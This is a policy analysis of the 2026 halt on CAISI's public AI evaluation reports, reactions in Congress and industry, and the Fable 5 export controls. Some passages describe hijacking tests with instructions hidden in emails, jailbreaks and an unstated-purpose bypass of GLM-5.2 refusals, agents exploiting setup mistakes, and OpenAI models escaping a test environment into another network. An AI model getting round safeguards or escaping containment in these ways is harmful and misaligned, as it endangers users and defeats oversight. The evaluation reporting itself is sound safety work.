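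Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which an outside partner's tests accidentally connected Anthropic's models to the internet. Any agency that tests models' hacking abilities, including CAISI, can learn from these accounts. If a classified program made the same mistake, testers elsewhere might never hear about it and could repeat it.

Publication also helps readers judge how far to trust a result. In the Zero Energy test, a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. UK AISI disclosed the error, so outside specialists can discount the result if they think the error mattered. A classified report could disclose the same error, but far fewer people could check whether it undermined the conclusion.

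UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder. That lag has been shrinking. The open-weight models it tested in 2025 were mostly six to ten months behind closed models at hacking, while newer ones were four to seven months behind. If only officials with security clearances knew this, a hospital or small software company might plan for more time than it has.

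Buyers and legislators would have to rely more on what developers say about their models. A developer may exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers, or play them down to avoid restrictions. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, skeptics suspected it was exaggerating. Willison pointed to UK AISI's results as independent support for Anthropic's claims, and the research organization Epoch AI later gathered the public evidence to check those claims.

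Members of Congress could still receive classified briefings, but they could not repeat the findings in a public debate. A company choosing between two models would get no briefing. The lack of published results also makes it harder for the public to judge government action against a developer. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, CAISI had published no report on either model, so the public had no American test results to compare with the decision.

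### Partial disclosure

The White House could let CAISI publish some results and withhold others. Senator Budd, who argued for publication, acknowledged the risk that adversaries would steal American technology. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

CAISI could delay its reports. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model came out, and the joint report on o1 had a similar delay. A short delay gives the developer time to fix flaws and avoids revealing a model that is still secret. A long delay would defeat the purpose of publishing, because a report six months late might describe a model that most buyers had already replaced.

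CAISI could also publish its scores and conclusions while redacting attack methods and sensitive test questions. The main danger is that officials might redact other results merely because they embarrass the government or a favored company. If CAISI listed the subjects it had redacted, readers could at least see where something was missing.

A third approach is to publish only broad trends. UK AISI's trends report combines results from more than 30 systems and avoids comparing particular models or developers. This protects the most sensitive information and helps legislators see how fast AI is improving, but it does little to help a company choose a model. Published trends can also go out of date quickly. The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, UK AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and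 later models improved faster still, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

CAISI could also treat each finding differently. Suppose it tests Heron, the imaginary model that will go to banks and power companies before its public release. CAISI finds that Heron solves 60% of a private set of hacking tasks and that a certain prompt gets past its safeguards. It also finds that Heron has discovered a previously unknown flaw in a popular email program and helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure.

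CAISI could publish the 60% score on the day of the public release and keep the tasks private. It could tell the maker of the email program about the flaw and mention it publicly once a patch was available. For the laboratory procedure, it could report that Heron helped novices and give the details only to the agencies that deal with biological threats.

If Heron's developer could block the prompt within a few days, CAISI could then report how often it had worked. If the developer could not block it, the banks and power companies would want to know about the problem before they installed Heron, but a public warning would also tell attackers that there was a way past its safeguards. CAISI might do better to warn those companies privately first.

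## How did developers, researchers and Congress react?

The June order drew little public reaction. A few researchers objected at once, and two members of Congress later wrote to the administration about it. No major AI developer seems to have publicly criticized the order, and hardly anyone has defended it.

Other news soon overshadowed the story. The Journal published it on June 9, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and on June 12 the government used export controls to restrict that model. *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from later in June, discusses the restrictions at length but gives the halt on CAISI's reports one neutral sentence. CAISI also hadn't published a full report on an American model since 2024, so few people would have noticed on their own that publication had stopped.

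### Objections from researchers

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argued that security and openness are compatible. She wrote on X that it was essential for national security agencies to be involved in AI, but that "pulling CAISI's evals from public view doesn't make the field more secure." She expected the order to leave "fewer eyes on the science." Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, shared her post on June 10 and called the news important and "scary."

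The Decoder had recently disputed CAISI's chart of the gap between American and Chinese models, which nobody outside the government could have done if the chart had not been published.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, stressed that CAISI and the intelligence agencies have different roles. If so, secrecy rules that suit the NSA may not suit CAISI.

Concerns about political independence also arose in the autumn, after the White House asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages AI programs at the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. If these critics are right, lifting the June order would not be enough,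 because readers would still wonder whether the White House had edited the reports.

### Senator Budd's letter

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. Much of his letter is about research. AI companies regularly work with outside groups to test their models, and Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He described CAISI as central to the government's efforts to support this work.

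His other main argument was about China. He credited CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and with finding security flaws in DeepSeek's models that businesses could then avoid. Both CAISI reports he cited are about DeepSeek. This was a shrewd choice for a letter to this White House, but DeepSeek is the easier case. Anyone can download its models and test them, so publishing the results gives away little. Budd did not explain how CAISI should handle an unreleased American model with dangerous abilities, beyond asking officials to let it publish "to the extent possible."

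Budd supported a large role for the NSA, whose expertise he called "world-class." He said in the letter that the country couldn't ignore threats such as malicious prompt injections, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. CAISI's unclassified research on agent hijacking deals with the same kind of attack, which suggests that some security work can be done in public.

Budd's letter is polite, sets no deadline and does not ask why officials had stopped the reports. His office's June 30 press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), drops the qualification "to the extent possible" from its headline and summary. A journalist who read only those might think that Budd wanted every report published, though the release also reprints the full letter.

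CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July, which was part of what he wanted, but there is no sign that his letter caused this.

### The August inquiry

The Associated Press reported that Congress "started asking" in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. The AP didn't say who asked, but Representative Khanna's August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick fits the description best.

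Khanna asked for the reasons behind the halt in the first of his four questions, which also covered changes in CAISI's leadership and the removal of the web page about its agreements with developers. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, leads with the lack of a permanent director and the gaps in CAISI's assessments of Chinese models rather than with the halt.

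Khanna's main complaint about publication was narrower than Budd's. He wanted CAISI to report how far Chinese models spread propaganda and censor their answers. He thought this was becoming more urgent because the models were improving quickly and the editor of the Communist Party's flagship journal had called AI an "action tool." He also reminded Lutnick that the administration's own AI Action Plan required CAISI to study the subject.

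Khanna argued that the missing findings left "a critical gap for the U.S. government." That would be true if CAISI had stopped testing for propaganda, but if it was still testing and keeping the results private, the gap would affect businesses and the public instead. An answer to his fourth question, on whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, could have settled which was the case, but Lutnick does not seem to have answered publicly by the September 1 deadline or since.

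Khanna also supported his case by citing the July assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. He therefore knew that CAISI had not stopped publishing entirely, and was objecting to gaps in what it published about Chinese models.

Five Democratic senators raised a different problem in a letter to six senior officials on August 3, 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly complained that the government was restricting American models through an opaque process. They pointed out that Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users within hours because it could not check users' nationality in real time. They warned that companies unable to predict such decisions might turn to Chinese models.

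The senators' nine requests included questions about what roles CAISI, the NSA and other agencies play in judging a model's risks, and whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking process. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators did not mention the halt on CAISI's reports in any of the requests, although published test results would have made the process they disliked easier to follow. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, so the senators had probably not received the public explanation they wanted.

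### What OpenAI wanted for CAISI

OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI on June 2, a week before the Journal's story and the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official, and the center would get faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that the main difference from the executive order is that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists in charge of testing.

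| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads the testing | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | CAISI, with staff and data from national security agencies |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity |
| What the tests cover | Cyber abilities | A model's advanced abilities, its safeguards and the risks that remain |
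| Time allowed | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | A deadline set by law, after which the developer may release the model anyway |
| Power to block a release | None under the order's testing provisions | None |
| Who learns the results | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | The public, from the developer |

The last row matters most for the June order, because OpenAI's plan would require a developer to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If the imaginary model Heron were covered, its maker would have to tell the public about any serious weakness CAISI found, even if CAISI published nothing. The risk is that the company would choose the wording and emphasis. OpenAI also wanted to allow redactions for security and trade secrets in companies' own safety reports, and would presumably want the same for CAISI's findings.

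The proposal would benefit OpenAI. It would override state laws on the same risks, leave release decisions to developers and let them proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, which could shut out untested competitors. But the proposal also includes compulsory testing and disclosure, which a company that simply wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to propose.

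Others also wanted a larger CAISI. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources*, published on June 25, 2026, in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, said CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity. On June 16, the Brennan Center, which is usually at odds with this administration, had expressed doubt that the agencies chosen for the new testing process were up to the job. Support for CAISI's expertise therefore did not divide neatly along party lines.

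### Did any company object to the order?

No major developer seems to have publicly criticized the June order itself. OpenAI's position is the most likely to be misread, because some coverage mentions its support for CAISI alongside the halt. Gizmodo correctly dated OpenAI's call to the week before the Journal's story. The Associated Press put the call next to Congress's questions about the missing reports, which could suggest that OpenAI had joined the complaint.

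On July 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a long post on AI policy, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), but did not mention the halt. He repeated the call for a stronger CAISI and suggested a role for it "at the center of testing." He also described CAISI as "strengthened under President Trump," five weeks after the Journal had reported that officials were silencing it. He praised the administration's goal of finishing the voluntary framework by early August and wrote that OpenAI was having constructive discussions about it.

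Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought industry leaders should appeal to the president. This was realistic, since Trump had postponed the executive order in May after Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him. If any executives made a similar appeal for CAISI, they did it privately.

The companies may have kept quiet because the order affected them little. Microsoft had praised the government testers' knowledge of national security risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had described fixing flaws that those testers found. CAISI's internal testing reportedly continued under the June order, so developers could still draw on its expertise and learn about flaws in their models. The order hurt outside researchers and customers most.

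Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons to avoid a dispute with the White House. Anthropic spent most of June trying to get its models back on the market. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 later that month, after discussions with the administration. Neither company would have gained much by opposing Cairncross over reports that mostly concerned Chinese competitors.

### Where the critics disagreed

The critics agreed that the government should test AI models, but wanted different things from the testing. Budd and Egan welcomed the involvement of national security agencies, and Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. OpenAI also wanted the agencies' help, but in support of a civilian center. These positions could be compatible in practice if someone decided which agency had the final say on publication, but none of the three specified one.

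Marcus's *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*, published the day after the export controls on Fable, welcomed the executive order's support for testing before release but called the testing provisions too weak because they were voluntary and focused mainly on cybersecurity. He wanted the government to go well beyond restoring CAISI's reports and examine widely used models for the full range of known risks. CAISI could not do that under its current agreements, whether or not it published the results, because developers can refuse to take part.

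That article does not mention the June order, which Marcus had called scary days earlier. By September he was complaining about secrecy again, this time in the new framework for testing models before release. He wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that "almost nobody knows what's actually in it."

Critics also had different fears about China. Budd and Khanna worried that Americans would learn too little about the faults of Chinese models, while the five senators worried that Washington was making American models look unreliable. Publishing more about DeepSeek would help with the first problem but would not reassure a foreign bank that feared losing access to Fable overnight.

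### Defenders and people who thought it mattered less

Hardly anyone seems to have publicly defended the halt on its merits. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston's statement to the Journal comes closest to an official defense, but it does not address publication. The Associated Press mentions people who thought closer ties to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But they were defending its informal reporting arrangement with the White House, and might still have wanted it to publish.

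The lack of defenders is only weak evidence that the order was a bad idea. To defend it, officials would have had to confirm an instruction that the White House had never acknowledged, and any specific example of a dangerous report might have been classified. Outside experts who agreed with the order had little reason to campaign for something that had already happened.

Some people thought CAISI had bigger problems than the halt. "CAISI isn't under threat," Transformer wrote in July. "But it has been sidelined." It listed the halt and the removal of the web page in May among the signs of this, but put more weight on CAISI's shortage of money and legal authority. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision.

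Publishing CAISI's findings might not change much if officials ignore the findings they already have. It could still give CAISI another source of influence, because members of Congress and customers could ask officials why they disregarded a particular result.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the Financial Times reported that CAISI and the NSA would "play a crucial role" in setting and monitoring new standards for AI models. This makes it less likely that officials meant to get rid of CAISI, though the agency could help write standards without publishing its test results.

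Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that there might be little interest in strengthening CAISI until "some scary thing happens." That same month, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The five senators opened their August letter with that incident, but asked for clearer rules, not for CAISI's reports.

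## Did CAISI actually stop publishing?

CAISI published nothing for several weeks around the June order, then resumed. On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press wrote, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research." But NIST's list of the center's publications has five items newer than the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of them came out before the AP story.

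Three of the five assess Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The other two, on methods and safety practice, are NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

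| Date in 2026 | What CAISI published | Days since the item before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | |
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | 77 |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, with UK AISI | 6 |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities | 56 |
| October 16 | Guidance on incidents, with the NSA and CISA | 29 |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | 39 |

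The longest gap between items on the list is the 77 days from May 1 to July 17, and about half of it came before the Journal's story of June 9. CAISI had gone longer between model reports before, with nearly five months between those on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and more than nine months between the report on o1 and the first one on DeepSeek. It published three reports on particular models in the 100 days after the Journal's story, as many as in its whole first year under the name CAISI. By December 5, however, 79 days had passed without another one.

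The order may not have delayed any report by much. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed its assessment of the model on July 8 and released it on July 17. Unless CAISI had another report ready in June, a ban on publishing would have had no visible effect until July 8, and this report came out nine days later.

### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2

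The GLM-5.2 report is 21 pages long and covers more than the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for mistakes in its setup.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. UK AISI also rated it level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had written itself.

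GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. CAISI ran it as an assistant in a simulated office and hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and hiding place, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

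The results on safeguards were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, even though each task could run to 300 messages. A criminal might therefore only need to leave out the reason for the request. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

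This report is fairly balanced, and parts of it are favorable enough for Z.ai to use in advertising. If officials were letting CAISI publish only what made Chinese AI look bad, they were applying that rule loosely.

### Scores for American models

An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report gives scores for three American models by name. The figures below are percentages, with CAISI's published margins of error.

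| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| PortBench (software) | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |

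ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most relevant of these tests to the fears about Mythos. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw. The easier ones are for steps such as making V8 crash, and the hardest are for making V8 run any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of all flags that the model earns.

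Mythos Preview's lead of 16.5 points over GPT-5.5 on this test is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's lead of about five points on CTF-Archive-Diamond might be due to chance, if the margins are standard errors, as they are in the report's charts. The report therefore gives some information about how two American models compare, though it is nominally about a Chinese one.

CAISI obtained these scores by testing versions of the American models without their filters, which it calls "system-level safeguards", but with their training to refuse harmful requests still in place. The public versions have the filters on. The developers presumably gave CAISI special access, so ordinary customers could not have produced these results.

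CAISI published hacking scores for Mythos Preview, tested without its filters, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Concern about Mythos was reportedly part of the background to the June order. If the order had banned publishing any findings about American models, either it was no longer in force by July 17 or someone had made an exception.

The row of scores for Mythos Preview is still much less than a report, because the appendix doesn't describe what the model did in the tests or where it failed. CAISI's tests of hijacking and safeguards covered three versions of Opus and GPT-5.5, but not Mythos Preview. A bank with access to Mythos Preview could learn from the table that the model is good at writing attacks, but not whether an outsider could turn it against the bank. The table also leaves out Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released by then.

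NIST's list shows no report devoted to an American model since June, but CAISI hadn't published one before then under its new name either. The two reports from 2024 came out when it was still the AI Safety Institute, so the lack of a new one doesn't show that the order changed anything. CAISI may have been preparing its first when the order came. That would fit the Journal's account well, because an order to stop publishing makes most sense if officials expected something to appear. There seems to be no public evidence of such a draft.

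### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make it available for download by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the model on July 23 and updated it on August 12. They called the assessment preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well behind the best American ones but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

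Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, a result that matters more to a defender than its average performance. UK AISI and CAISI took this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Khanna noted that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

One figure does not match CAISI's report from six days before. GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in the earlier report. The difference does not affect the ranking, but it is nearly three times the margin of error for the earlier score, so the testers probably ran the test somewhat differently.

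The joint assessment also discloses less about American models than the GLM-5.2 report did. Its written findings give averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. These may have been newer models whose scores the developers or the U.S. government wanted to keep private. Or the names may have been unnecessary, since the purpose was to assess Kimi K3 and an average is enough to show how far behind it was.

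CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on September 17, after the model came out on August 14. CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, which had also tested the model. Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so its comparison with Claude deserves some caution, but the post shows that an American developer was citing CAISI's published work in late September.

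CAISI's reports became narrower over the summer. The report on GLM-5.2 covered mathematics, science, software, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, while the next two concentrated on hacking. The executive order gave cyber to other agencies, but officials probably didn't want to keep CAISI away from cyber results in general, since they let it publish these reports. Like the May report, the reports left out censorship and propaganda.

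### The autumn guidance

CAISI wrote its October guidance with the NSA and CISA, two of the three agencies that run the classified benchmarking process. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. An agent that moves money without permission could cause one. If the agent moved the money because an attacker had hidden instructions in an email, it would not be a control incident, because the attacker would count as having instructed the agent. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become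 one.

Much of the advice addresses problems that testers had earlier in the year. Operators should tell agents clearly what they may and may not do, which UK AISI had reportedly failed to do before its July incident. They should also restrict internet access to approved destinations where possible, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

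The last practice is "Share Information Publicly", which is slightly awkward advice from the government if CAISI was still under orders to keep its own findings private. The advice and such an order are compatible in principle, since telling the public that an agent escaped is different from publishing what a model can do. The guidance draws on experience with real systems, but it is meant to give advice rather than report test results. Its publication therefore shows that CAISI could still issue public documents with the security agencies, but is little evidence of whether it could publish a new evaluation.

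The November draft, NIST SP 2400-801, is about how to measure uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to do something. If 20% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 30% can do it with a model's help, the uplift is ten percentage points. Such studies are among the best ways to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

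### Was the Associated Press wrong?

The Associated Press was wrong if it meant that CAISI had stopped publishing altogether. CAISI had published the incident guidance about three weeks before the story, and the assessment of GLM-5.3 less than two months before. The AP's account of Congress's questions in August has a similar problem, because the GLM-5.2 report had been public for two weeks by then, and roughly half of its findings were about security and safeguards.

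The statement could be right in narrower senses. CAISI's staff used to publish studies of evaluation itself, like the one on agent hijacking, and NIST's list shows no new such study since the order. A reporter interested mainly in American companies could also have noticed that no reports were devoted to their models. This was true in November but had been true since December 2024, so "stopped" would be misleading without the date.

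The new name may have added to the confusion. All three assessments came out under the name CAISI, and by November 8 only the incident guidance on NIST's list carried the name CAISSI, so someone who searched for the new name could easily have missed most of the center's recent work. This is a guess, and the reporter may simply have relied on what former officials told her.

Not everything NIST publishes about AI comes from the center. On November 2, NIST announced a report on a workshop held in May (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A week later it released a draft guide to the terms for attacks on AI systems and the defenses against them (NIST, 2026). Both announcements came from NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Program and neither names the center, so they are not evidence that the center was still publishing.

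### Why did reports still appear?

Neither of the July assessments mentions a pause, an exemption or an approval process. Any explanation has to rely on what CAISI published and when, and several explanations fit.

The pause may have ended. Gizmodo described the halt as temporary, and five weeks would be a reasonable length. But officials had reportedly tied the halt to carrying out the executive order, and that work was unfinished on July 17, when the agencies still had two weeks to complete the classified benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. Officials could have decided by then that CAISI's reports did not interfere with either. If so, Khanna had apparently not been told, because he was still asking about the halt in mid-August.

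Alternatively, officials may have exempted Chinese models. This would explain why all three assessments are about Chinese models, and it would fit the AI Action Plan's instruction that CAISI publish its research on them. But all three reports that CAISI published before the order were also about Chinese models, so one would expect the same pattern even without an order. An exemption would also have to let CAISI publish American models' scores for comparison, including those of Mythos Preview.

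The order may also have been narrower from the start than the press accounts suggest. For example, officials might have told CAISI not to publish what it learned from testing unreleased American models, and someone who heard this secondhand might have described it as a halt on all public reports. This would account for everything that has appeared since, because the American models named in July were already known to the public and their developers had described their abilities at length. Such a rule would also have been fairly sensible, because the case for secrecy is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company and the government has seen.

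A requirement for officials to approve each report would be the hardest of these possibilities to detect. The GLM-5.2 report contains a small hint of such a requirement. Its cover is dated July 8, but it quotes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so somebody was still editing it on the day of its release. Nine days would be enough for a White House review, but a government office could also ordinarily take that long to check and format a long document. The Kimi K3 assessment came out so soon after the model that any review must have been quick. UK AISI coauthored it, and officials in Washington may have been reluctant to delay a joint publication with the British government.

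The most likely explanation seems to be that the order was narrow or had an exemption with the same effect. This doesn't require an unannounced change of policy between June and July, and it would mean the Journal's sources were right about the instruction itself, if not about its breadth. But there is little evidence to favor it over a short pause, because CAISI was not publishing full reports on American models even when it was free to. If CAISI publishes one now, that would be good evidence that no ban on such reports remains, but a continued lack of them would be much harder to interpret.

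## How has the government used and disclosed its testing since June?

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. It does not appear to have published any test results to support either decision. Over the summer it finished the rules for reviewing future models, and it kept those secret too.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

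At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued for records of the government's AI reviews. According to its *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the letter.

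According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable. Sy and Hudgins's PBS report, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, traced the warning to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told White House officials that same Friday that researchers had found a way through Fable's guardrails. Unless officials had already seen the research, the government had only hours to check the claim.

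Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. It said the technique involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the research also considered the government's response an overreaction.

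A fairly simple test could have helped. The government could have given the same code to Fable, using the technique, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then published how many serious flaws each found. The counts would have revealed little about the technique, which Anthropic had already described in outline. A test on one body of code would not show what else the technique could unlock, which officials might say was their worry. They could have tested it on other code too, but no such results seem to be public.

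CAISI's role is unclear. Anthropic wrote that "the US government", UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on this without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. The statement doesn't name CAISI, which seems to have tested the model days before the directive. Transformer later concluded that CAISI had little influence on the decision. A warning from another company apparently influenced it more than weeks of organized testing did.

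Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the directive, called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The executive order's classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks, so the government could not have used it. The government could have used CAISI's tests and may have looked at them, but it has not said so.

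### The legal basis

A U.S. official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce restricted access to the models through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company that it now needs a license to export something. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted access for all foreign nationals. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

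It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. But someone who prompts Fable sees only its answer, not the model's code or trained parameters. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could argue that AI is different because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this a stretch, since the rules already exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

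Rozenshtein (2026) was less skeptical in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether the directive was legal.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited group. In a letter seen by Axios (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited "significant progress" from Anthropic's work with officials. Government agencies chose the "trusted partners" who got access, and according to Protect Democracy, nobody has published the partners' names or the selection criteria. In a June 30 post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and said it would start restoring access the next day.

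Lutnick's phrase suggests that someone in the government had assessed Anthropic's changes, but it doesn't show what they measured or what result would have been good enough. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The government may also have decided that the original concern was exaggerated. Customers would want to know which explanation is right, because either Fable had been less safe than Anthropic claimed or they had lost access to it for more than two weeks with little reason.

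### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations vetted by the government. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the risk analysis company RANE attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release.

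OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI paused the release at the White House's request and consulted ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios heads. It made the model generally available on July 9, about two weeks after confirming the limits.

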